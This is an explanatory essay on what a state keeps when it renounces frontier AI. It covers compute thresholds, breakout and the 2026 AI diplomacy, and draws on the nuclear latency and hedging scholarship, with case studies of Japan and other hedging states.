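# Latent AI Capability: What a State Keeps When It Gives Up Frontier AI

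## What it would mean for a state to give up frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A state has a latent AI capability when it could build such systems fairly soon but has not done so. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where scholars call a country "latent" if it has the laboratories, materials and engineers for a bomb but has no bomb. A handful of companies build frontier AI today, most of them in the United States and China, and a growing number of politicians, researchers and company heads want governments to agree on limits to that work. Any such agreement would have to deal with countries that stop building but keep the means to start again.

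Suppose that a country of forty million people signs a treaty under which it will never develop frontier AI, and in return the larger powers give it cheap access to their own models. The country has a few hundred researchers who know how to train large models. It has a national cluster, a data centre full of AI chips that the government bought for its universities and hospitals. It also has a domestic company that sells a chatbot in the national language and software to banks. The treaty doesn't restrict any of these, so after the signing the researchers keep publishing, the cluster keeps running and the company keeps selling. If a later government changes its mind, it can build on all three. The neighbours know this. The cabinet that signed the treaty knows it too, and that may be part of why it agreed.

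### How developers make a frontier model

Such a country can keep the ingredients of a frontier model, so it helps to know what they do. Nearly all current frontier systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true fragment more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. After this phase, called pretraining, developers give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and adjust the weights to favour whatever led to success.

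All of this takes compute: the chips, data centres and electricity needed to do the arithmetic. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single operations on numbers. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A good AI chip of that period sustained roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice, so one chip would need about 1,270 years to do that training. Ten thousand such chips, wired together to work as one machine, would need about 46 days. Leaving a national cluster of that size in place would therefore matter, even though frontier models now take much more compute than GPT-4 did and developers often use more compute on failed and exploratory runs than on the final one.

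Compute is useless without algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the methods for training it. Researchers keep improving these, and this algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers also need data, including text, code, images and, increasingly, worked solutions and the output of other models. They need people too, because much of what a good training team knows is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that documents do not fully convey. One example is knowing how to tell in the third week of a training run that something went wrong in the first week.

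Training a frontier model produces a file of weights. Whoever holds the file can run the model without repeating the training, and copying it costs next to nothing. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A copy of the weights fits on a few disks, so it is much easier to hide than a large data centre, which draws power on the scale of a town.

### Renunciation, latency, breakout

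Renunciation here means a state's binding promise not to develop AI above an agreed limit. A company that pauses a training run or a government that merely follows a cautious policy has not renounced anything, because neither has made a promise that other states could hold it to. A state has latency if it has not produced the renounced technology but could do so fairly soon. Some states keep latency on purpose so that they can still choose to build, which the nuclear literature calls hedging. Breakout is the move from latency to the renounced capability, whether openly or secretly.

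Credibility is how much reason others have to believe that a promise will hold. The government in the example may be sincere, but its neighbours also have to consider the next government, what it would gain by breaking out, and whether they would notice in time.

A promise not to build frontier AI also has to define where the frontier lies. A fixed limit does not change over time. It may be a level of capability, such as the performance of a particular year's best model on agreed tests, or an amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though it only helps to decide which models carry extra duties. A moving limit keeps the state behind whoever leads. For example, the state might agree to stay two years behind the world's best model, or never to use more than a hundredth of the compute in the largest known training run.

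Whether the limit is fixed or moves with the frontier matters a great deal, because a fixed limit constrains a state less over time, while a moving one becomes harder to reach. If the limit is a fixed level of capability, algorithmic progress means that training the forbidden model takes less compute every year, so a country can get closer to building it with the chips it already has. If the limit is a fixed quantity of compute, the forbidden run stays the same size, but the models a state can train below the limit improve, so the promise excludes less and less of what its drafters feared. If the limit moves with the frontier, the country has to catch up with a leader whose chips, methods and staff have all improved since it stopped, and the cluster it kept becomes less useful every year.

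The gains from breaking out differ too. A state that crosses a 2027 line in 2032 gets a model of 2027 quality. That matters a great deal if such a model is dangerous in itself, for instance because it helps people make biological weapons, but much less if the state wanted to catch up with its rivals.

A moving limit also depends on the leaders continuing to advance, so it suits an arrangement in which the mid-sized state renounces frontier AI and the great powers do not. If the leaders stopped as well, the limit would become fixed where they stopped. Some proposals fit neither kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, argues for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, which OpenAI would raise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Such a limit changes by judgement and does not follow the leader, so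 it would behave like a fixed one between revisions.

### The trade-off

Signing is easier for the government in the example because it can keep the cluster, the company and its researchers, and so gives up little. Without them, it would lose jobs, tax revenue and services in its own language, as well as a fallback if the larger powers cut off access to their models.

The assets a state keeps make it easier for the state to promise to give up frontier AI, but its neighbours would rather it kept less, because those assets make the promise harder to believe. They need hardly any trust to accept the promise if the state could not build frontier AI within ten years, but a lot if it could do so in eight months.

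People disagree about how much harder latent capability makes it for a state to keep a promise to give up frontier AI. One view is that the capability is a temptation, and that a government that could build frontier AI within months will want it in the first crisis. The opposing view is that governments decide to build for other reasons, mostly fear and ambition, and that the capability determines only how long they would take. If so, a state with a large, well-inspected AI industry might be a safer partner than one with a small industry that nobody can check. No state has made such a promise, so there are no AI cases that could settle the question, but nuclear history offers some evidence.

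### The nuclear precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It counts the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from other members, and all members undertake to pursue negotiations towards nuclear disarmament in good faith.

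Each non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors then check that nuclear material in the country has not gone into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though they have accepted some inspections voluntarily. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

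The treaty forbids nuclear weapons but leaves members most of the ability to make them. A member may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, both of which yield material for reactors or bombs, as long as it does so under inspection. The imaginary AI treaty above would likewise leave most of the ability in place, but it has no inspectorate and no equivalent of uranium, a scarce substance that inspectors can weigh.

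### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty exists for renouncing AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, which the American text calls "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese text calls AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest purpose for it, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for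 testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Bessent counted among the trip's main achievements an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, but reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Even in Bessent's account, the agreement covers how militaries use AI, and both countries remain free to build whatever they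 like.

Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A few days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. This is denial rather than renunciation, because China has promised nothing. Bessent attributed China's few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may still buy under licence, to its efforts to build its own chips. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

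The main document inside the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding". Nautilus pointed out that it is not legally binding, and quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, who noted that it does not mention slowing down. The most useful criticism comes from *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire by a writer who negotiated security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment. It points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt controls and audits, and use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. By law, that committee's own agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable,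 and the accord is none of these. A treaty renouncing frontier AI would need to be all four, and the governments signing it would trust each other less than the accord's signatories do.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed on 23 September goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This is the closest that a legislator in a leading AI country has come to renunciation, but a national law makes no commitment to other states, and a later Congress could repeal it.

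The companies' own proposals stop well short of a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, but many people in Washington share his reason. He wants laws that slow the work down. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, these would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers such thresholds to caps on compute but gives no values for them. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

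Other governments have mostly asked for common rules. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None would require a country to stop developing frontier AI. The summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, so even on the British timetable an agreement is a year away. EU ministers called for a global safety agreement on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

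The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that its outgoing secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. President Macron of France said at the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets.

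All these initiatives concern how countries and companies should build frontier AI, on the assumption that they will keep building it. There is no case of a state giving up frontier AI to study, so claims about latent AI capability have to rest on proposals, models, measured trends, and the record of the many states that could have built nuclear weapons but did not.

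## Nuclear latency and the kinds of nuclear hedging

To study why so many countries stopped short of building nuclear weapons, scholars first had to decide which countries could have built them. Their counts have ranged from about 30 to nearly 70, largely because they disagreed about which part of the work is hard. They also had to distinguish a country's ability to build a bomb from its desire for one.

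### The steps to a bomb

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon must first obtain fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It must then build the material into an explosive device and fit the device to a missile, an aircraft or another means of delivery. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a study of states that could build the bomb but have not, reports wide agreement that obtaining the material is by far the hardest part.

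Bomb makers have used two materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Uranium from the ground is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates the two only a little, so the gas has to pass through many in a row. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3–5%. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives 20% as the lowest concentration practical for a weapon. Weapon designers prefer around 90%, because they then need less material.

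Reactor fuel is much closer to a bomb than these percentages suggest. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the others. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and when that is included, roughly three-quarters of the work comes before the 4% mark. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore already learned to do most of what a bomb requires.

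Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium. The fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do this remotely, behind thick shielding. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant therefore has plutonium it cannot use, and Fuhrmann worries far less about such countries.

Building the device is easier, at least if the state has enough highly enriched uranium and will accept a crude weapon. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another, and American scientists were so sure it would work that they did not test it before Hiroshima. Plutonium needs a more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. Making a warhead small and tough enough for a missile takes serious engineering, much more than making a bomb that an aircraft can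 drop.

### Why scholars draw the line at enrichment and reprocessing

The main reason to treat these processes as the threshold is that they take so long to master. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, draws on a 2005 study of the countries that tried. On average, they took about six years to show that they could enrich or reprocess at all, and ten to produce significant quantities of bomb material. Of the eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and those seven needed an average of fifteen years to get a large plant running. A state with a working plant may therefore be one or even two decades ahead of a state that starts from nothing.

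American intelligence reasoned similarly early on. In June 1958 the CIA judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only countries without nuclear weapons that could get them within five years. Other countries also had strong industries, but these three had fissile material or could soon obtain it.

Political scientists used to score countries' nuclear latency on indicators such as steel production, electricity supply and the number of chemists and nuclear engineers. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) showed in *Almost nuclear* that one such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material.

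Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treated nuclear latency as a question of how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to. He used this question to criticise a claim that officials and campaigners often repeated, that 35 to 40 countries could make a bomb within months. The claim holds only for countries that already have the fissile material, and most of the 35 to 40 did not.

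Defining latency by time usually gives the same answer as defining it by working enrichment or reprocessing plants, but not always. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised state today might need less than a year, even without such a plant, if it made the bomb its top national priority. Belgium is a milder example. Its reprocessing plant closed in 1974, while Argentina announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium. By the plant definition, Argentina was latent in the early 1980s and Belgium was not, yet Fuhrmann believes Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb first.

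Researchers mostly measure nuclear latency by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants rather than estimating breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a weapon. Inspectors can visit a plant, and historians can find out when it opened and closed, but any estimate of breakout time depends on assumptions about how hard the government would try. Even for Japan, which has one of the best-documented nuclear industries, estimates run from under six months to two years. Anyone measuring latent AI capability would have to choose between the same two methods.

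### Who has been latent

Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, because they reasoned that a country without one was very unlikely to enrich or reprocess. They then searched trade journals, official lists and other open sources for every enrichment or reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. They counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and they recorded a country as having none only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued one. The first version of their dataset listed 241 plants in 31 countries. After further work with nuclear engineers, Fuhrmann now puts the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries. He does not claim to have found every secret plant, and he is least confident about recent years.

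The total combines very different capabilities. About 40% of the plants in the 2015 version were laboratories, and Algeria and Romania built one facility each, while Russia and the United States built more than a dozen apiece. Fuhrmann therefore distinguishes partial latency, where a state can make grams of fissile material in a laboratory, from full latency, where it can make enough for at least one bomb. The gap between them is large, because the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

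According to Lodgaard, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency, and another ten built weapons. One of those last ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. So 23 of the 33 countries never built nuclear weapons.

Other scholars give slightly different numbers. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 latent states. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, in *Atomic Ambiguity*, count 13 states that have ever had nuclear weapons, presumably because they include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed and returned them to Moscow. On these counts too, most countries that learned to make bomb material did not make bombs.

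In the 2015 data, 22 of the 31 countries had at least one plant with a military role, meaning that it belonged to a weapons programme, was intended to supply one, or had the armed forces involved in building or running it. If all ten countries that built weapons are among the 22, then twelve of the 21 that did not, or more than half, also had such a plant at some point. This suggests that electricity was not their only interest.

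### Hedging as a choice

A list of plants does not show what governments wanted them for. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former official, gave the standard definition of nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again*, published in the winter of 2002–03. He wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many governments had neither pursued the bomb nor given it up. He defined hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least seeming to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity.

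Since seeming to have the option can be enough, a government may hedge with less capability than it lets others believe it has.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, thought hedging covered too many different situations to be useful as a single category. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) asked how states pursue the bomb, whereas most earlier work had asked why they want it. He identified four strategies. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and China, build as fast as they can. Hiders build in secret. Sheltered pursuers, such as Pakistan, build under the protection of a great power that could stop them but has reasons not to. Hedgers hold back. Narang argues in his 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, that hedgers have not failed, because they "intentionally choose to not try, yet".

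He sorts hedgers by their reason for holding back:

- A technical hedger sees no pressing need for nuclear weapons, but its nuclear industry gives it a base to build from if a need arises.
- An insurance hedger relies on a nuclear-armed ally and prepares for the possibility that the ally will abandon it.
- A hard hedger feels threatened and has no such ally, but its politicians do not agree on building the bomb.

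The Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb* quotes Narang describing the hard hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". If a consensus for the bomb forms, the state stops hedging and adopts one of the other three strategies. The most useful part of the scheme for anyone dealing with a hedging state is that each type has a different trigger. An insurance hedger needs reassurance from its ally, but that does little to influence a hard hedger, whose restraint depends on an argument inside its own government.

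Fuhrmann records a country's capability separately from its aims, and divides programmes into those racing for a bomb and those hedging, which keep the option open. This lets him compare two countries with the same equipment and different intentions. He admits that aims are hard to establish, because foreign governments, and officials within one government, interpret the same programme differently. He also thinks that many famous cases of countries "giving up" the bomb involved hedgers who had never fully committed to building it, so there was less of a reversal than it seemed.

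### Latent without hedging, hedging without latency

The Netherlands is the clearest example of a country that has the capability and shows no sign of wanting to use it. It hosts a large enrichment plant belonging to Urenco, which the British and Dutch governments own with German utilities. Fuhrmann and Tkach name the Netherlands as a latent state that has shown no serious interest in nuclear weapons.

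More countries may soon be in this position. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Some governments are therefore considering building their own enrichment plants as a hedge against fuel shortages. Those plants would also make them latent nuclear powers.

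Yugoslavia was the opposite case, with little nuclear capability but openly stated intentions. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". At the time it had only research reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade. Fuhrmann and Tkach concede that one could reasonably leave Yugoslavia off the list of latent states, because its plants could make only laboratory amounts of plutonium. Narang also counts Turkey and Saudi Arabia among today's hedgers, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, and neither had an enrichment or reprocessing plant when his book came out.

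Capability and intention are hardest to tell apart in cases of technical hedging. A country with a civilian nuclear industry and no pressing enemy looks the same from outside whether its leaders value the weapons option or have never thought about it. Only evidence of their private discussions can show which is true, and governments rarely release such records while the question still matters.

### Sweden, Brazil, Germany and South Korea

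Sweden fits Narang's scheme best. It was neutral, close to the Soviet Union and outside NATO, and its politicians disagreed about the bomb. From the late 1950s the government put off the decision while military scientists kept studying weapons under the heading of protection against nuclear attack. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Narang calls it a hard hedger, and Levite's definition covers it too. Its capability is less clear-cut because the CIA's five-year estimate rested partly on what Sweden could soon obtain, so the country ranks higher when judged by time to a bomb than by the plants it had.

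Brazil is hard to classify. Narang calls it a technical hedger, along with Argentina, and a secret 1978 paper from Brazil's National Security Council, quoted by Fuhrmann, supports him. It said that latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country". But Brazil's navy developed its centrifuges in secret, and President José Sarney revealed the achievement only in 1987. Fuhrmann and Tkach observe that every state that built enrichment plants covertly arguably had a dedicated weapons programme, though they add that scholars still dispute how much some of these states wanted the bomb. On that reading, Brazil was closer to pursuing weapons than "technical" suggests. The disagreement is over whether secrecy or stated purpose is the better guide to intention. The 1978 paper is also only one document, from a military government whose services had different ambitions.

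Germany still enriches uranium at a Urenco plant in Gronau, although it closed its last power reactors in 2023. Fuhrmann's book names it as a latent state alongside Brazil and Japan, and Narang calls it an insurance hedger because its restraint depends on American protection. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, takes a different view in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, where he says that nobody worries much about Germany's share in Urenco, partly because Germany is not in any real sense close to making a weapon. All three can be right. Germany has the hardest ingredient of a weapon within reach, has shown no sign of working on the rest, and might reconsider its restraint if the alliance failed.

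South Korea pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s until the United States pressed it to stop, and in 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had separated a little plutonium and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in laboratory experiments. It has never run a larger plant, so by Fuhrmann's criteria it is partially latent at most. Narang counts it as a hedger, and the MIT article groups it with Germany and Japan as an ally that might pursue its own programme if American support wavered. It has a large reactor industry and many experienced nuclear engineers. If Fuhrmann is right that a determined industrial state might need less than a year, South Korea could be much closer to a bomb than Algeria or Romania ever was.

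## Japan and Iran: one capability accepted, one opposed

Japan and Iran both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and both learned to make bomb material while insisting that they wanted it for electricity. The United States consented to Japan building up its stock, but in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's plants. Yet by the measure that negotiators applied to Iran, Japan is much closer to a bomb than Iran is, so whether other states accept a capability must depend on something besides its size.

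### Tokyo's secret studies

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics. Within weeks, Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, had written a secret paper on how Japan should respond for the Cabinet Research Office, a small Japanese intelligence agency. He accepted the logical case for a Japanese bomb, but thought that Japan could not afford an arsenal able to survive a Chinese or Soviet attack, and that both the Japanese public and Washington would oppose a Japanese bomb. He advised relying on the American "nuclear umbrella", the US promise to defend Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary, while keeping a latent ability to build a bomb in case one became unavoidable. Civilian nuclear power and satellites launched on Japanese rockets would show other countries that Japan had this ability.

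Kishi (2018), in *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration*, counts at least 17 reports on nuclear policy that the office commissioned between 1963 and 1970. Six weeks after the date on Wakaizumi's report, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato met President Johnson, promised that Japan would stay non-nuclear, and received Johnson's assurance of protection. Kishi finds it hard to believe that the report had no influence on Sato, but he has no direct proof that it did.

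In December 1967 Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them, or let anyone bring them in. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) reports that he privately called the principles "nonsense". Meanwhile the Cabinet Research Office had asked another group whether Japan could build a bomb. The group reported in 1968 that a few plutonium bombs would be well within Japan's technical and financial means. But the plutonium would have to come from a British-built reactor, where Japan had promised Britain it would accept inspections. The group thought breaking this promise would be damaging and unlikely, and its 1970 political report advised against a bomb.

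Foreign Ministry officials stated the hedge most plainly in a 1969 study. They wrote that, whether or not Japan joined the treaty, it would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons". Two years later Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, wrote that he thought nuclear weapons would do little for a small, crowded country that would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange. But if Japan could develop them at any time, he reasoned, the United States would worry about proliferation and keep protecting Japan. Kubo wanted to influence Japan's ally more than its enemies, which makes him a near-perfect example of what Narang calls an insurance hedger.

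These papers are limited evidence that Japan developed the nuclear fuel cycle as a weapons option. The government let its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, fall behind schedule, which would be surprising if weapons were the main purpose, and in the same years it became more dependent on the United States for nuclear fuel and technology. Probably the nuclear industry wanted the fuel cycle for its own reasons and security officials were happy to have it.

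The treaty divided the government for a decade. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* traces the argument through Foreign Ministry documents. In 1966 the ministry's disarmament office wanted the treaty to have a limited term so that Japan could change its policy later. In 1969 the ambassador in Washington, Takezo Shimoda, urged Tokyo not to join, because Japan and West Germany might use their potential to build weapons as leverage to make the nuclear powers disarm. Industry feared that inspectors would leak its trade secrets. Japan signed early in 1970 and ratified six years later.

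Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 8 June 1976, partly to secure enriched uranium from the United States. In January 1975 the ministry had argued internally that this supply depended on ratifying early, and that a Japanese bomb was unrealistic anyway. Japan gave up an option its officials thought they would never use, but it kept the nuclear industry it would need if they changed their minds.

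### Reprocessing with advance consent

American suppliers provided most of Japan's reactor fuel, and the supply agreement gave Washington some control over what Japan did with the fuel after use. In 1977, when the Tokai plant was ready to start, the Carter administration delayed it. India had exploded a nuclear device three years earlier using plutonium from a civilian programme. After months of argument the Americans agreed to limited operation, and Japan needed further American approvals for the next decade.

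An agreement that came into force in 1988 ended this. It gave Japan advance consent for thirty years to reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants and use the plutonium. Either government could suspend the arrangement if it saw a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. The agreement has continued automatically since its first term ended in July 2018, but either side can now end it on six months' notice.

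The plant meant to use this consent is at Rokkasho, in the north of Japan's main island, where construction began in 1993. At full capacity it would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for roughly a thousand bombs at the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes for a first weapon. The Japan Times (2017) described Japan as the only state without nuclear weapons that was going ahead with commercial reprocessing. The 2025 accounts from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*, list Rokkasho as still under construction and Tokai as being decommissioned.

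Most of Japan's plutonium has therefore come from reprocessing contracts with Britain and France. At the end of 2025 Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 21.7 tonnes were in Britain, 12.8 in France and 9.9 in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan separated and used no plutonium that year, but its stock at home grew by 1.3 tonnes because France returned that much in mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for ordinary reactors.

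Japan's policy since 2018 has been to shrink its plutonium stock, which was then nearly 47 tonnes. That year, the head of the country's atomic energy commission called a reduction a "must" and mentioned Japan's relationship of trust with the United States (Associated Press, 2018). Japan has since reduced the stock by less than three tonnes.

The IAEA inspects all of the material in Japan. Its inspections rely on accounting, in which operators record what enters and leaves each plant, measure what is there, and compare the two. At the reprocessing sites, which hold about 3.8 tonnes, the measured amount for 2025 was 3.2 kilograms less than the recorded amount. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement error or from powder sticking to equipment. Japan has also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the sites a state has declared. That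 access allowed the agency to conclude in June 2026 that it had found no diversion of declared material in Japan during 2025 and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### How long Japan would need

The commonly quoted estimates for Japan, six months to two years, are at the short end of the range. Samuels and Schoff found some of six months or less and others of at least ten years. Much of the gap arises because some estimates are for building one device, while others are for the much larger job of building a force that could survive a first strike and hit back, which might need missile submarines, a command system and better intelligence. A secret study for the government in 2006 considered an intermediate goal, trial production of a miniaturised warhead, and estimated that it was at least three to five years away.

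Japan's plutonium is also less suited to weapons because it comes from power reactors, where long irradiation builds up unwanted isotopes. According to the Cabinet Office, only about two-thirds of the plutonium held in Japan is fissile, compared with well over 90% of weapons plutonium. The unwanted isotopes give off heat, as well as neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. The US Department of Energy holds that a state could still make reliable weapons from such material. Samuels and Schoff think Japan would more likely use the centrifuges at its Rokkasho enrichment plant to make highly enriched uranium.

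Japanese researchers already work on shaped explosives, the behaviour of metals under shock, and high-speed radiography, all of which bomb designers need. Few have worked with plutonium metal, and none has designed a warhead or has anywhere to test one. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from months to years, depending on whether analysts expect first-rate engineers to learn the rest quickly or think it requires tacit knowledge that takes longer to acquire.

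Political and legal obstacles are harder to include in an estimate of breakout time. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, foreign suppliers have rights over material they provided, and a government in a hurry would have to expel or deceive the inspectors. Polls put average support for the non-nuclear principles at more than 70%, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Япония сказала Вашингтону нет по ядерным миссиям* (2026). Most of these obstacles delay the decision to break out, and breakout time is counted only from that decision. But utilities, universities and parliament could keep obstructing afterwards, and estimates of a few months don't include that delay.

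### The argument over the three principles

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to loosen one of Japan's three non-nuclear principles, the one against bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Within weeks of taking office, she declined to promise parliament that Japan's revised security documents, due by the end of 2026, would keep all three. That December, an official in her office told reporters off the record that Japan should have nuclear weapons. After an uproar, the government reaffirmed the principles.

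The debate has since stayed on American weapons. In June 2026 the junior coalition party asked for a "realistic review" of the ban on introducing them. In August, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Takaichi described the three non-nuclear principles as current policy but, unlike her predecessors, did not pledge to maintain them. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN seized on this change in a commentary, *Takaichi's nuclear ambiguity signals Japan's remilitarization drive* (2026). In October she rejected sharing arrangements that would station American warheads in Japan, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets. A week later she told parliament that her government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

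By late November an exception to Japan's non-nuclear principles looked likely. The government planned to keep the principles in the new documents but was considering a clause that would allow nuclear weapons into the country during an emergency, according to UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*, which relays The Japan Times. According to Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*, the exception covers temporary port calls by American ships carrying nuclear weapons and builds on a Japanese foreign minister's 2010 statement. It would bring the rules closer to past practice, since Japanese governments deliberately ignored for decades American ships that might have had such weapons aboard.

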